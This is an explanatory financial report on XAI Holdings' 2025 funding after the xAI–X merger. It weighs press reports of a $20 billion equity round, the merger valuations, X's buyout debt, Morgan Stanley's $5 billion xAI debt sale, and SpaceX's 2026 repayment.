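# XAI Holdings' 2025 talks to raise $20 billion after the merger of xAI and X

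## xAI, X and their merger in March 2025

Elon Musk formed XAI Holdings on 28 March 2025 to own two companies he already controlled, the AI developer xAI and the social network X, formerly called Twitter. Weeks later, the press reported that XAI Holdings was in talks to raise about $20 billion. At the end of June, the bank Morgan Stanley announced a $10 billion package, made up of $5 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity.

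Firm figures for XAI Holdings' finances came out only a year later. xAI and X were both private in March 2025 and did not have to publish their accounts, as Ortutay (2025) noted in *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion*. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought XAI Holdings in February 2026. When SpaceX then prepared to sell shares to the public, it had to file accounts that include xAI and X. These accounts appear in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), hereafter the "SpaceX prospectus".

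### Debt, equity and valuation

A company can raise cash by borrowing or by selling new shares. It must repay debt with interest even if its business does poorly, and lenders often take a claim on its assets in case it cannot. It never has to repay equity, the money it raises by selling shares, but the buyers then own part of the company and existing shareholders own a smaller percentage.

If a company has 80 shares and investors agree to buy 20 new ones at $1 million each, the existing shares are worth $80 million at that price. This is the pre-money valuation. Adding the investors' $20 million gives a post-money valuation of $100 million, and the new investors own 20% of the company. If the company had instead borrowed the $20 million at 10% interest, its owners would have kept all of it, but they would owe $2 million a year in interest and eventually have to repay the $20 million. Such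 valuations apply the price of a few shares to all of them, so the existing shares can be valued at $80 million without anyone having paid that amount for them.

Investors in private companies usually buy preferred stock, which ranks ahead of common stock if the company is wound up or sold. According to SpaceX, holders of xAI's preferred stock could take either the price originally paid for the shares or what the shares would fetch as common stock, whichever was greater. If the company in the example later sold for only $50 million, the new investors would get their $20 million back with preferred stock on these terms, but only $10 million with common stock. If it sold for $200 million, they would convert their shares to common stock and receive $40 million.

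### The two companies before the merger

xAI began operations in March 2023. Its main product is the chatbot Grok, and it trained its models on a large cluster of computers in Memphis, Tennessee, known as Colossus. It paid for this mostly by selling preferred stock in lettered rounds. Series A went at $1.00 a share. In 2024, according to SpaceX, xAI sold 584.9 million Series B shares at $11.97 and 277.1 million Series C shares at $21.65. That makes $7.0 billion for Series B, a billion more than xAI had announced in May 2024, and $6.0 billion for Series C. The price of a share rose by 81% between two rounds in the same year.

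In *All in the Family*, the valuation adviser Davis (2025) gives a pre-money valuation of $44 billion and a post-money valuation of $50 billion for Series C. Davis puts the stake sold at 13.6%, but this divides the $6 billion raised by the pre-money valuation. The buyers' stake was 12%, which is the $6 billion divided by the post-money valuation.

xAI did not close another funding round before the merger, although one had been reported. On the day of the merger, Bensinger's Reuters article *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company* repeated a media report that xAI had recently raised another $10 billion at a valuation of $75 billion. Davis also relies on that round, with the proviso "assuming the raise closed". The SpaceX prospectus, however, shows the same number of preferred shares outstanding at the end of March 2025 as at the end of 2024, and SpaceX, xAI and X together raised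 only $899 million from issuing shares in that quarter. xAI had therefore last sold preferred stock at $21.65 a share, in Series C.

X is an older and very different business that sells advertising, subscriptions and access to its data. Musk bought it as Twitter in October 2022 for $44 billion, partly with bank loans, and renamed it the following year. Twitter's revenue in 2021, its last full year before the purchase, was $5.1 billion by Davis's figures. In 2024 X and xAI together had revenue of $2.6 billion, including $1.7 billion from advertising. They made an operating loss of $1.6 billion and spent a further $5.6 billion on equipment and buildings, up from less than $0.5 billion the year before. SpaceX does not publish separate accounts for the two, so each one's share of the loss is unknown.

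X's standing with investors had improved by early 2025, though. Shortly before the merger, it sold nearly $1 billion of new shares at a price that valued its equity at about $32 billion, Fortune (2025) reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter. The $899 million in the accounts is consistent with this report. The buyers included Musk; Darsana Capital Partners, which already held some of X's debt; and 1789 Capital, which had backed xAI and SpaceX.

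### The exchange of shares

Musk announced the merger in a post on X on 28 March. He valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt). The two valuations total $113 billion in equity, or $125 billion including the debt. The name XAI Holdings appeared the same day in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025).

Although Musk described the deal as xAI acquiring X, both companies became subsidiaries of the new parent. The deal involved no cash. Shareholders received one share of the parent for each share of xAI and 2.776 for each share of X. Before this ratio was public, Davis reasoned that if it followed Musk's figures, xAI's shareholders would own about 71% of the new company and X's about 29%.

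In a share exchange like this, only the ratio between the two valuations affects how much of the new company each shareholder gets. If Musk had valued xAI at $160 billion and X at $66 billion, every shareholder would have received the same stake. The combined valuation of $113 billion starts to matter when the company next sells shares for cash, because existing owners will not want to sell for less. It is best read as the owner's opening figure for later investors.

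The merger price was largely Musk's own figure. SpaceX confirms that he held a majority of the votes in both companies, so no independent buyer bargained with an independent seller. Morgan Stanley advised both sides, according to Davis. Sullivan & Cromwell listed Musk, xAI and X as its clients in *xAI and X Merge in a $113 Billion Transaction* (2025). An xAI investor told Bensinger that Musk had not asked investors for approval. Davis did not know whether either board had set up a committee of independent directors, and thought it unlikely that Morgan Stanley had given a formal opinion that the terms were fair.

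The merger valued X at $33 billion, close to the valuation in its share sale earlier in the year, but Musk had been on both sides of that sale, as he was in the merger. Including debt, X was valued at $45 billion, $1 billion more than Musk had paid for Twitter, and the analyst Gil Luria told Bensinger that this was no coincidence. xAI's $80 billion valuation had less support. It was 60% above the post-money valuation from the Series C round a few months earlier, and xAI had not completed a sale of new shares since.

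Few shareholders seem to have minded. Many, including Fidelity, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, had invested in both companies, so they stood to lose less from a skewed exchange ratio. The Saudi investor Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, whose companies held large stakes in both, said he had asked for the merger. Davis found no litigation, and suggested that xAI's owners were content to get X's data and X's owners were glad to hold a stake in an AI company.

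The $113 billion figure also probably counts one asset twice. X had received a quarter of xAI in return for access to its data. Davis estimates that later funding rounds had diluted this stake to around 12%. At Musk's $80 billion valuation of xAI, the stake was worth $9.6 billion, leaving $23.4 billion of X's $33 billion valuation for the social network itself. The SpaceX prospectus allows a rough check. X held 250 million Series A shares, and a post-money valuation of $50 billion at $21.65 a share implies about 2.3 billion xAI shares in all, so the stake was nearer 11%, or $8.7 billion. If X's $33 billion included the stake, as Davis supposes, the same shares are also part of xAI's $80 billion. Counting them once puts XAI Holdings at about $104 billion.

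Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX treated the merger as a reorganisation under one owner and carried over the old book values. It therefore never recorded the $80 billion valuation of xAI or the $33 billion valuation of X in its accounts, which cannot be used to check either figure.

### The debt that came with X

Musk rounded X's debt to $12 billion, and Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) repeats that figure. The loans and notes that SpaceX lists for X at the end of 2024 total $12.56 billion. Nearly all of this debt dated from the purchase of Twitter, when banks gave X a term loan of $6.7 billion and two bridge loans of $3 billion each. A bridge loan is meant to last only until the borrower finds longer-term financing. The interest rate on these two rose by half a percentage point every three months, up to a ceiling.

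| Loan | Amount | Interest | Position in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term loan of 2022 | $6.57 billion at end of 2024 | SOFR plus 6.5% | Outstanding, due October 2029 |
| Senior bridge loan | $2.97 billion at end of 2024 | Floating, at most 9.5% | Paid off in February |
| Junior bridge loan | $3.0 billion at end of 2024 | Floating, at most 13% | Paid off in February and April |
| Term loan of 2025 | $4.74 billion in February, $5.97 billion from April | Fixed, 9.5% | Outstanding, due October 2029 |

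SOFR is the US benchmark overnight interest rate. If it stands at 4%, X pays 10.5% on the 2022 term loan.

The banks had planned to sell these loans to investors in 2022, but X's results worsened, and for two years the banks could not find buyers at an acceptable price. Demand recovered early in 2025, which Bensinger's sources attributed to X's better results and investors' appetite for anything connected with AI. One source said the banks had sold all the debt at once in February. This cannot be quite right, since $1.2 billion of the junior bridge loan was still outstanding on the day of the merger and X replaced it only in April. Fortune reported separately that Morgan Stanley was selling "the final bits" of the buyout debt.

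The 2025 loan replaced X's bridge loans almost dollar for dollar, so X's debt did not fall. Quarterly increases had already raised the interest rates on the bridge loans to their maximums, 9.5% on the senior part and 13% on the junior part. The new loan charged 9.5% on the full amount, which saves about $105 million a year on the $3 billion junior part. In return, X would have to pay lenders $107.13 for every $100 it repaid early until October 2026. The lenders also had first claim on substantially all the assets of X and its subsidiaries.

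The debt was a heavy burden even at the lower rate. Interest on debt across SpaceX, xAI and X came to $1.58 billion in 2024, and X owed all but $57 million of their combined borrowings at the end of that year. According to Fortune, X's annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation were nearly $1.5 billion by its own measure. Davis cites $1.2 billion for 2024, from material the lenders prepared for the sale of the loans. Neither amount was enough to cover X's interest, even before any spending on xAI's computers, and the merger brought in no cash because it was an exchange of shares.

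## What unnamed sources said about the $20 billion talks

On 25 April 2025, four weeks after the merger, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that XAI Holdings was talking to investors about raising roughly $20 billion. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk's xAI Holdings in talks to raise 20bn dollars from investors*, the company had not decided on a total, which could exceed $20 billion, and the terms could still change. Only one of the people gave a valuation, which was more than $120 billion. Verdict (2025), also drawing on Bloomberg, added that the talks were at an early stage and that the company aimed to raise the money in the coming months. xAI did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

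The $20 billion round would have been half the size of the $40 billion round that OpenAI had announced a few weeks earlier.

### Reporting and repetition

Many outlets carried the story within a day or two, which made it look better supported than it was. Reuters, Verdict, Techzine's *Musk hopes to raise $20 billion for xAI* and the news service Odaily were all repeating what Bloomberg's sources had said. Geek News Central's *Musk’s xAI Holdings Is Reportedly Raising The Second-Largest Private Funding Round Ever* combines items from TechCrunch, CNBC and Reuters that do the same. Verdict was less cautious than Reuters, attributing the valuation to "sources" when Reuters had attributed it to one person.

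Before Bloomberg's story, CNBC reported on 21 April from its own sources that Musk had told xAI's investors on a call the previous week that he was looking to put "proper value" on the company. NBC Connecticut carried the report as *Musk says he's looking to put ‘proper value' on xAI*. Musk did not explicitly mention a funding round. The people who described the call to CNBC took his remark as a sign that a large one was coming, but CNBC could not confirm that xAI was looking for money.

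The same people said the company had discussed a potential revenue run rate of $1 billion or more. A run rate is a month's or quarter's revenue projected over a full year. The figure was presumably for xAI alone, since xAI and X together already had revenue of $2.6 billion in 2024. If so, the $80 billion valuation Musk had put on xAI three weeks before the call was up to 80 times this revenue, which xAI may not yet have reached. His remark suggests he thought even that valuation was too low.

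CNBC repeated Bloomberg's story alongside its own report of the call, in an article Newsio reposted as *Elon Musk's xAI Holdings in talks to raise $20 billion*. CNBC's sources gave no amount, so the call supports the idea that Musk was preparing to raise money but doesn't confirm the $20 billion.

Better confirmation came on 10 June in Reuters' *Morgan Stanley markets $5 billion for Elon Musk-owned xAI in loans, bonds* (2025). The article is mainly about the debt, but it also cites at least four people who said that xAI had been in talks to raise about $20 billion in equity, which is more specific than the "funding" in the April reports. Some of these people may also have spoken to Bloomberg, so the two reports are not necessarily independent, but Reuters did its own reporting. According to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s xAI seeks $113bn valuation in share sale* (2025), one person also told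 the Financial Times that a larger sale of new shares would probably follow a small staff share sale. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the talks took place, though their terms are much less certain.

The April talks may also have been a second attempt. According to Verdict, Bloomberg had reported in February that xAI was seeking $10 billion. That round did not close before the merger. Two of Reuters' sources said Musk had at first explored raising money alongside the merger, but that the plan did not go forward. They may have meant the February round or a different plan. Musk and his team had been testing investors' interest in the combined company since the merger, and by late April the target was twice the February figure.

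### Which investors

Bloomberg's sources did not identify the investors in the $20 billion talks. The names in the coverage come from other deals or are guesses. Verdict lists the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz and the investment firm Valor Equity Partners as participants in the February talks. Techzine wrote that Musk would probably turn again to Antonio Gracias, the founder of Valor, and Luke Nosek of the investment firm Gigafund, because both had backed his companies before. It cited nobody who said that either had been approached this time.

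Valor was offering xAI shares to investors that spring in a separate deal. The Wall Street Journal described it from deal documents, in an article that To Vima republished as *A side hustle for friends of Musk*. Gracias offered wealthy investors stakes in a partnership that held $750 million of SpaceX shares and $250 million of xAI shares. The Swiss bank UBS marketed the deal to clients with at least $50 million in assets, who had to invest at least $1 million each. Valor would charge 1% a year, plus a 20% performance fee if SpaceX's shares rose by more than 8% a year.

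The Journal did not connect this offer with the $20 billion round. Valor had invested $1.15 billion in xAI since 2024, and it was selling outsiders a share in stock that only insiders could get. Even if all $250 million had gone to XAI Holdings, it would have been little more than 1% of the target. The offer is also weak evidence of demand for xAI, because buyers had to take three dollars of SpaceX stock with every dollar of xAI stock. SpaceX's valuation had grown by 67% in the second half of 2024, so SpaceX may have attracted many of them.

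Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, PIF, can also be mistakenly linked to the wrong round. On 11 July, after Morgan Stanley had announced the $10 billion package, the Financial Times reported that PIF would probably play a "large role" in an investment in XAI Holdings that was the subject of new talks. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI reportedly raising new funding at up to $200B valuation* (2025), which summarises that report, adds that the other investors and the amount were unclear.

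### What a valuation of $120 billion meant

The reports do not specify whether the $120 billion valuation included the new $20 billion (post-money) or excluded it (pre-money). The merger had valued the existing company at $113 billion, so its valuation would have fallen to $100 billion if the new money was included and risen to $120 billion if it was not.

| Reported valuation | If pre-money | If post-money |
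|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | Existing company worth $120 billion, 6% more than at the merger; new investors own 14.3% | Existing company worth $100 billion, 12% less than at the merger; new investors own 16.7% |
| $200 billion | Existing company worth $200 billion, 77% more than at the merger; new investors own 9.1% | Existing company worth $180 billion, 59% more than at the merger; new investors own 10% |

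Bloomberg's source said "more than" $120 billion, which also allows a third possibility, that investors would have accepted the merger valuation of $113 billion unchanged. Their $20 billion would then have brought the post-money valuation to $133 billion. A fall to $100 billion seems the least likely of the three, because Musk controlled the company and had just told investors that he wanted a proper value for it. But the April report is not evidence of a rise, since it fits an unchanged price equally well.

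The staff share sale in June supports the claim that the price had not changed. According to the Financial Times article in The Irish Times, xAI was launching a $300 million tender offer in which staff could sell existing shares to new investors, so the company itself would receive nothing. The price valued the group at $113 billion, the same as at the merger. A month later the New York Times reported the outcome from internal documents. According to Shanthi M's (2025) summary in *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Snags Backing From Dozens Of PE Investors*, about two dozen firms put in $250 million, including the private equity firm TPG, Cathie Wood's Ark Invest and Sequoia.

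Two newspapers reported the sale, one relying on people close to the deal and the other on documents, and outside investors do seem to have paid the merger price. But they bought only $250 million worth, about 0.2% of a company valued at $113 billion. Even if two dozen firms paid that price for 0.2%, investors might not have paid it for the 14% to 17% that XAI Holdings would have had to sell to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $120 billion.

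While staff were selling shares at a valuation of $113 billion, two sources told Reuters on 10 June that the $20 billion round would still value the company at more than $120 billion. Two others said that figures as high as $200 billion had come up. The top of the reported range had risen by two thirds since April, while the bottom was unchanged. Reuters did not say whether the $200 billion figure came from investors or from the company, and it may have been discussed without anyone offering to invest at that valuation.

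Reuters' *Musk's xAI raises $5 billion each in fresh debt and equity* (2025), which reports Morgan Stanley's announcement of 30 June, is more definite. It mentions the $20 billion talks again and describes "some investors" as valuing the company at up to $200 billion. It cites no source for this, and the rest of the sentence closely follows the report of 10 June, so it is probably the same information in firmer words. There is no sign that the valuation rose further in the last three weeks of June.

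The $200 billion valuation came up again on 11 July, for another round. The Financial Times gave a range of $170 billion to $200 billion. One source told Bloomberg that XAI Holdings was moving to raise another $10 billion at a valuation of up to $200 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Seeks Up to $200 Billion Valuation in New Funding* (2025). Musk answered on X the same day, "xAI is not seeking funding right now. We have plenty of capital." His statement appears to contradict the July reports, but it doesn't show whether he was seeking $20 billion in April, before the company had the earlier $10 billion.

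### What the money was for

Paying down X's debt is the only use of the money that Bloomberg's coverage attributes to a source. Verdict attributes this to one person, who said only that the company could use the money that way. Spending on AI was the other obvious purpose, given the cost of xAI's computers, but the April reports do not say how the company would have divided the money.

Several outlets reported a monthly interest cost for X's debt that was almost twice the actual amount. Techzine and TechCrunch, the latter as quoted by Geek News Central, both put it at $200 million. That would be $2.4 billion a year, but both gave annual interest of just over $1.3 billion in the same sentence.

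The monthly figure is a mistake. *New financials from Musk's X debt sale show changing company* (Arroyo, 2025), a Bloomberg article that Fortune carried on 25 April, reported that X had paid about $200 million in debt-servicing costs "in March alone". Verdict also gave the figure for March only. Loan payments can vary from month to month, and debt servicing can include fees and repayments as well as interest, so the March payment does not show what X paid in other months.

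The loans themselves give the same answer. With SOFR at 4%, X was paying 10.5% on its 2022 term loan and 9.5% on the new fixed-rate loan. For what remained of the junior bridge loan Arroyo gives 14%, a point more than the ceiling SpaceX later reported, but the difference is only $12 million a year. Interest on the three loans, in that order, comes to:

$6.57bn × 10.5% + $4.74bn × 9.5% + $1.2bn × 14% ≈ $1.31bn a year

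This is about $109 million a month. Interest of $2.4 billion a year on $12.5 billion of debt would mean an average rate of 19%, well above the rate on X's most expensive loan. The higher figure does not fit later reports either. In 2026, SpaceX refinanced the debt of X and xAI, which by then included xAI's own borrowing. Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt* put the previous interest bill for Musk's companies together at $1.8 billion a year.

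Even at a cost of $1.3 billion a year, there was a case for paying off the debt with new equity, but repaying the $12.5 billion would have used more than 60% of the $20 billion round. The early-repayment charge on the fixed-rate loan would have added about $425 million. Most of the money from investors who wanted a stake in an AI company would have gone toward paying for Musk's purchase of Twitter.

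That would have left about $7 billion for AI. In June Bloomberg reported that xAI was burning through $1 billion a month, the figure in the headline of InvestmentNews' *Can Morgan Stanley sell Musk AI firm debt*. At that rate, $20 billion would have lasted 20 months, but the $7 billion left after paying off X's lenders would have lasted only about seven.

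## The $5 billion of debt sold through Morgan Stanley

Morgan Stanley began offering lenders $5 billion of xAI debt on 2 June 2025, just over five weeks after Bloomberg reported the $20 billion talks. *Musk's xAI selling $5 billion in debt through Morgan Stanley* (Amodeo and Wagner, 2025) lists a floating-rate term loan, a fixed-rate term loan and senior secured notes. Lenders had until 17 June to commit. xAI wanted the money for general corporate purposes, which can include almost any spending.

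Under the opening terms, which Reuters (2025) reported on 10 June, xAI would pay SOFR plus 7% on the floating-rate loan and 12% on the rest of the debt. Lenders would provide $97 for every $100 of the floating-rate loan that xAI had to repay. xAI had no credit rating. Junk bonds, the debt of companies that rating agencies consider risky, yielded 7.6% on average at the time, according to Tracy, Wang and Barbuscia.

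According to The Star's *Morgan Stanley seeks broader pool of investors* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg report, only investors willing to put in at least $50 million could see xAI's revenue, earnings, cash flow and projections at meetings on 5 June. The figures showed that xAI was spending far more than it took in.

Investors also heard that xAI was worth $94 billion, up from $51 billion at the end of 2024. The earlier figure is close to the $50 billion valuation in the Series C round, so both figures probably refer to xAI without X. If so, xAI's valuation had risen 18% since the merger. Adding X's $33 billion gives $127 billion, which fits the "more than $120 billion" reported for the equity talks. But there is no sign that anyone had bought shares at the $94 billion valuation, and lenders presumably heard it from the people selling them the debt.

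Morgan Stanley had more than $3.5 billion of orders at the launch but only about $5 billion a week later, just enough to cover the sale. It began approaching smaller lenders that it had left out at first. Meanwhile, on 5 June, Musk and President Trump fell out in public, and Trump said he would consider ending government contracts with Musk's companies. Some potential lenders had liked the deal partly because Musk was close to Trump. X's existing loans fell to as little as 95 cents on the dollar and then partly recovered.

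Musk's feud with Trump may have mattered less than xAI's finances. Three bond investors told Tracy and colleagues that they had turned the debt down. One pointed out that xAI had never made a profit and had no rating, and was also wary because of Musk's Twitter loans.

### A sale without a guarantee

Morgan Stanley sold the debt on a "best efforts" basis, according to Reuters' sources, meaning the bank did not promise xAI a particular amount or commit its own money.

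In a guaranteed, or underwritten, sale, the bank promises the borrower the full amount and then looks for buyers. If investors will pay only 90 cents on the dollar for $5 billion of loans, the bank must either sell at a $500 million loss or keep the loans. In a best-efforts sale, the borrower takes this risk. If investors order only $4 billion, the borrower gets $4 billion, and if they want a higher interest rate, the borrower must pay it or not borrow.

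Seven banks led by Morgan Stanley had guaranteed the Twitter loans in 2022, so they had to keep the debt when investors did not buy it. Reuters thought banks probably wanted to avoid a repeat, though it added that best-efforts sales are not unusual and that the economic outlook was uncertain.

The law firm Davis Polk, which advised the banks, gives some support to the unnamed sources. Its *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering* describes the firm's clients as "placement agents", the usual term for banks that find buyers for bonds without buying the bonds themselves. Its *xAI $2 billion term loan facility* also mentions an "initial lender", but this need not contradict the sources, because one bank often funds a loan at closing and then passes it on to investors who have already committed.

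### Better terms for lenders

Around 17 June, Tracy and colleagues prematurely reported that the debt had sold in full and on time, at the opening rates. On 20 June, Bautzer (2025) reported in *Musk's xAI extends deadline and ups yield on bonds following lukewarm demand* that xAI had extended the deadline from Tuesday 17 June to that Friday and was offering a higher yield. Between these two reports, Arroyo and Shah (2025), in *Can Morgan Stanley sell Musk AI firm debt if it's burning $1B*, put xAI's cash burn at $1 billion a month, which Musk dismissed as "nonsense".

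| Part of the debt | First offer | Final terms |
|---|---|---|
| Secured notes, $3 billion | 12% | 12.5% |
| Fixed-rate term loan, $1 billion | 12% | 12.5% |
| Floating-rate term loan, $1 billion | SOFR plus 7%, at 97 cents on the dollar | SOFR plus 7.25%, at 96 cents on the dollar |

The final interest rates in the table match those in SpaceX's accounts, and all three parts were due on 30 June 2030. SOFR was 4.34% in mid-July, according to MNI's *STIR*. If it had stayed there, a lender who held the floating-rate loan for five years would have earned about 12.2% a year on the first terms and 12.7% on the final ones, including the gain from buying at a discount. Lenders got about half a percentage point more on every part than under the first terms. The change added $22.5 million to xAI's annual interest and reduced what it received for the floating-rate loan by $10 million.

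xAI made other concessions too. Lenders were worried about its finances, and in response it decided to raise another $4.3 billion of equity and changed the debt documents, according to *Elon Musk's xAI raises debt offering yield to close $5B deal* (2025), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Extra equity helps lenders because shareholders lose their money first.

Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk's X and xAI plan to fully repay $17.5 billion* (2026) describes two changes to the documents. One restricted asset transfers, which a borrower can otherwise use to move valuable property, such as computer chips, into a subsidiary that the lenders have no claim on. The other capped xAI's secured debt, limiting how many later lenders could share the same collateral. These protections may have been worth more than the extra half point, since the lenders' main risk was that xAI would run out of cash.

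### "Tepid" and "oversubscribed"

Morgan Stanley announced on 30 June that it had completed the sale. According to the full statement, reproduced in Pulse 2.0's *xAI*, the debt was "oversubscribed" and its buyers included "prominent global debt investors". Reuters mentioned this alongside its own earlier report of "tepid" demand.

Morgan Stanley's and Reuters' descriptions of demand can both be accurate. A sale is oversubscribed when orders exceed the amount on offer. Tracy and colleagues reported that by about 17 June investors had ordered roughly 1.5 times the debt available, or $7.5 billion. But similar junk bond sales usually attract 2.5 to 3 times the amount on offer, and a portfolio manager who passed on the notes told Bautzer that a good deal attracts three to four times.

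Investors can attach a minimum rate to an order, and Bautzer suggests that many had probably agreed to buy only at a higher yield. That would explain why xAI had to pay more when it already had $7.5 billion of orders. For example, if investors had ordered $4 billion at a minimum of 12% and the other $3.5 billion at a minimum of 12.5%, xAI would have been $1 billion short at 12% but would have had orders for 1.5 times the debt at 12.5%. The actual split is unknown, as is the final total of orders.

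"Oversubscribed" also means little without the price, because almost any debt will attract enough buyers if the interest rate is high enough. Morgan Stanley's statement gives neither the rate nor the ratio of orders to debt. The changes made during the sale are better evidence, and they show that demand was weak at the original price. A borrower can usually cut its initial rate when demand is strong, but xAI raised its rate, extended the deadline and gave lenders more protection. 9fin, a credit news service, also reported that Morgan Stanley had improved the terms for lenders to get the deal "over the line".

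The buyers benefited from the improved terms. At the end of 2025, SpaceX estimated that the notes were worth $3.17 billion, 6% more than their face value, so by then investors would have accepted less than 12.5% interest.

Three more banks, Barclays, MUFG and UBS, joined the deal late. According to the sources for Bloomberg Law's *Last-Minute Twist on xAI Deal Adds Banks Beyond Morgan Stanley* (2025), xAI had asked for the banks to be added so that it could maintain relationships that might help with later financings.

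### Why xAI combined debt with equity

Morgan Stanley said that raising debt and equity together lowered xAI's overall cost of capital and gave the company access to more sources of money.

The first reason depends on shareholders wanting a higher return than lenders. If shareholders expect 20% a year and lenders 12.5%, raising $10 billion equally from both costs about 16% a year, compared with 20% for equity alone. The real saving is smaller, because the company has to pay interest before shareholders get anything, which makes the shares riskier and raises the return shareholders want. At 12.5%, the debt was cheap only compared with equity.

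The stronger reason for selling debt was that it gave xAI access to money from the many funds that buy bonds and loans but not shares in private companies. According to The Star, credit investors were particularly keen on xAI because they rarely had a chance to invest in AI.

### The guarantors and the yearly cost

The merger had put X and xAI under one parent but did not combine their debts. X.AI LLC borrowed the new money. X.AI Corp. and five of its subsidiaries guaranteed the two loans, promising to pay if X.AI LLC did not, and the same five subsidiaries guaranteed the notes. These subsidiaries include CTC Property LLC, which has a data centre campus, and MZX Tech LLC, which arranged to rent power equipment for a data centre. X Corp., which owed X's debt, was not a guarantor.

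If xAI had stopped paying, its lenders could have pursued the companies behind its AI business, but they would have had no direct claim on X's advertising revenue. X's lenders kept their first claim on X's assets and did not have to share it with the holders of the $5 billion of new debt, but they had no claim on the xAI companies that guaranteed that debt.

It is unclear whether the parent company guaranteed the notes. SpaceX names X.AI Corp. as a guarantor of the loans, but for the notes it names "xAI", its label for the parent, which may just be loose wording. Even if the parent did guarantee the notes, noteholders would have had a claim on X only through the parent's shares in it, behind X's own lenders.

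With SOFR at 4.34%, the yearly interest comes to:

$4bn × 12.5% + $1bn × (4.34% + 7.25%) ≈ $616m

At the 9.5% rate on X's 2025 loan, interest on $5 billion would have been $475 million a year, $141 million less than on xAI's debt. X had obtained that rate only a few months earlier, but X had positive earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and Musk was still on good terms with Trump. X's older floating-rate loan, at SOFR plus 6.5%, is closer to xAI's terms, but X agreed to that margin in 2022, so it is a poorer guide to what lenders wanted in 2025.

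Together, X and xAI now owed about $1.9 billion a year in interest, more than 70% of their combined revenue in 2024.

### Repayment in March 2026

xAI kept the debt for only eight months. On 2 March 2026, a month after SpaceX had bought XAI Holdings, Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley was telling lenders to expect full repayment. Its sources said the lenders had not learned where the money would come from. Wallstreetcn pointed to the $20 billion of equity that xAI had raised in January, but SpaceX in fact took out a $20 billion bridge loan. It repaid xAI's two loans on 2 March and the notes on 5 March. With X's loans, the total was $18.9 billion, including $1.16 billion in charges for paying early.

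Early-repayment charges compensate lenders for interest they had expected to earn. SpaceX lists the charge for repaying xAI's loans as 3% of the amount repaid until June 2027 and 1% for the following year. For the notes, it lists 6.25% until July 2027 and 3.13% for the following year. At 6.25%, the charge for repaying the notes in March 2026 would have been $187.5 million, but SpaceX paid $518 million, or about 17.3%. The charge on the loans was $221 million, about 11% of what xAI still owed on them, compared with the listed 3%.

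A "make-whole" clause, which is common in bond contracts, would explain the price of the notes. It requires a borrower that repays before a set date to also compensate lenders for the interest they would have earned until then. Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the notes were structured to stay outstanding for at least two years. If that period ended on 15 July 2027 and the $106.25 price applied from then on, an investor who kept $100 of notes until that day would have received about $17 more in interest and then $106.25, or $123 in all. Discounted at 4% a year because the money arrives early, that total is worth about $117 in March 2026, almost exactly what SpaceX paid.

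Investors who bought the notes in June 2025 received about $126 for every $100 they lent, including about $8.50 of interest. Borrowing the $5 billion cost xAI and SpaceX about $1.2 billion over eight months, counting interest, early-repayment charges and the discount on the floating-rate loan.

SpaceX was paying 4.58% on the bridge loan at the end of March. On $5 billion, that saves nearly $390 million a year compared with xAI's original interest bill. At that rate, it would take almost two years to recover the $739 million in charges on xAI's debt, so the saving alone was a weak reason to repay so soon. A more urgent reason was that, by buying xAI, SpaceX had taken on so much debt in its subsidiaries that it broke the terms of its own credit line with a group of banks. The banks waived the breach on the day SpaceX took out the bridge loan, and changed the terms to allow the refinancing.

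The bridge loan also ended the separation between the two groups of lenders, because X Corp., X.AI LLC and CTC Property LLC all guaranteed it. Its final repayment date was in March 2028. In June 2026, after SpaceX raised $86 billion by selling shares to the public, Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026) reported that SpaceX planned to sell at least $20 billion of bonds. According to Outlook Business, SpaceX then sold $25 billion of bonds to refinance the debt from X and xAI.

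## The equity sold and where the money went

Morgan Stanley disclosed even less about the equity than about the debt when it announced the $10 billion package on 30 June 2025. It called the $5 billion of equity a strategic investment separate from the borrowing, but did not name the investors or give the price. SpaceX's accounts show that XAI Holdings sold 174.8 million Series D preferred shares during 2025 at $36.56 each, or $6.4 billion in total, and that SpaceX bought almost a third of them.

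### Who bought the Series D shares

In mid-June, Bloomberg reported that xAI was in talks to raise $4.3 billion of equity on top of the debt. The figure came from material xAI had shared with investors, according to Business Report's copy of the article, *Musk’s xAI in talks to raise $4.3 billion in equity funding* (2025). That makes it firmer than the April target of $20 billion, which Bloomberg attributed only to unnamed people. Morgan Stanley declined to comment, according to Cyprus Mail's *Elon Musk’s xAI seeks $4.3 billion in new funding* (2025).

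xAI needed the money because little of its earlier funding remained. It had raised $14 billion by selling shares since 2023, but only $4 billion of that was left on 31 March, according to TipRanks' *Musk’s xAI in talks to raise $4.3B in equity funding, Bloomberg reports*. SpaceX's accounts support the $14 billion figure, since Series A, B and C add up to $13.75 billion, excluding the shares that X received for its data.

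At the end of 2025, SpaceX held 54.7 million of the 174.8 million Series D shares and other investors held 120.1 million. At $36.56 a share, SpaceX paid $2.0 billion, as the press had reported that summer, and the others paid $4.39 billion.

The total is $1.4 billion more than Morgan Stanley announced, probably because XAI Holdings kept selling Series D shares after 30 June. If the $5 billion included SpaceX's $2 billion, other investors had agreed to put in $3 billion by then and added $1.4 billion later. Their purchases would then come to $4.4 billion, excluding SpaceX's money, which is close to the $4.3 billion that xAI was seeking in mid-June. But the SpaceX prospectus gives no sale dates for Series D, and its list of unregistered share sales covers only SpaceX's own stock. XAI Holdings could have sold the shares at any time between April and December.

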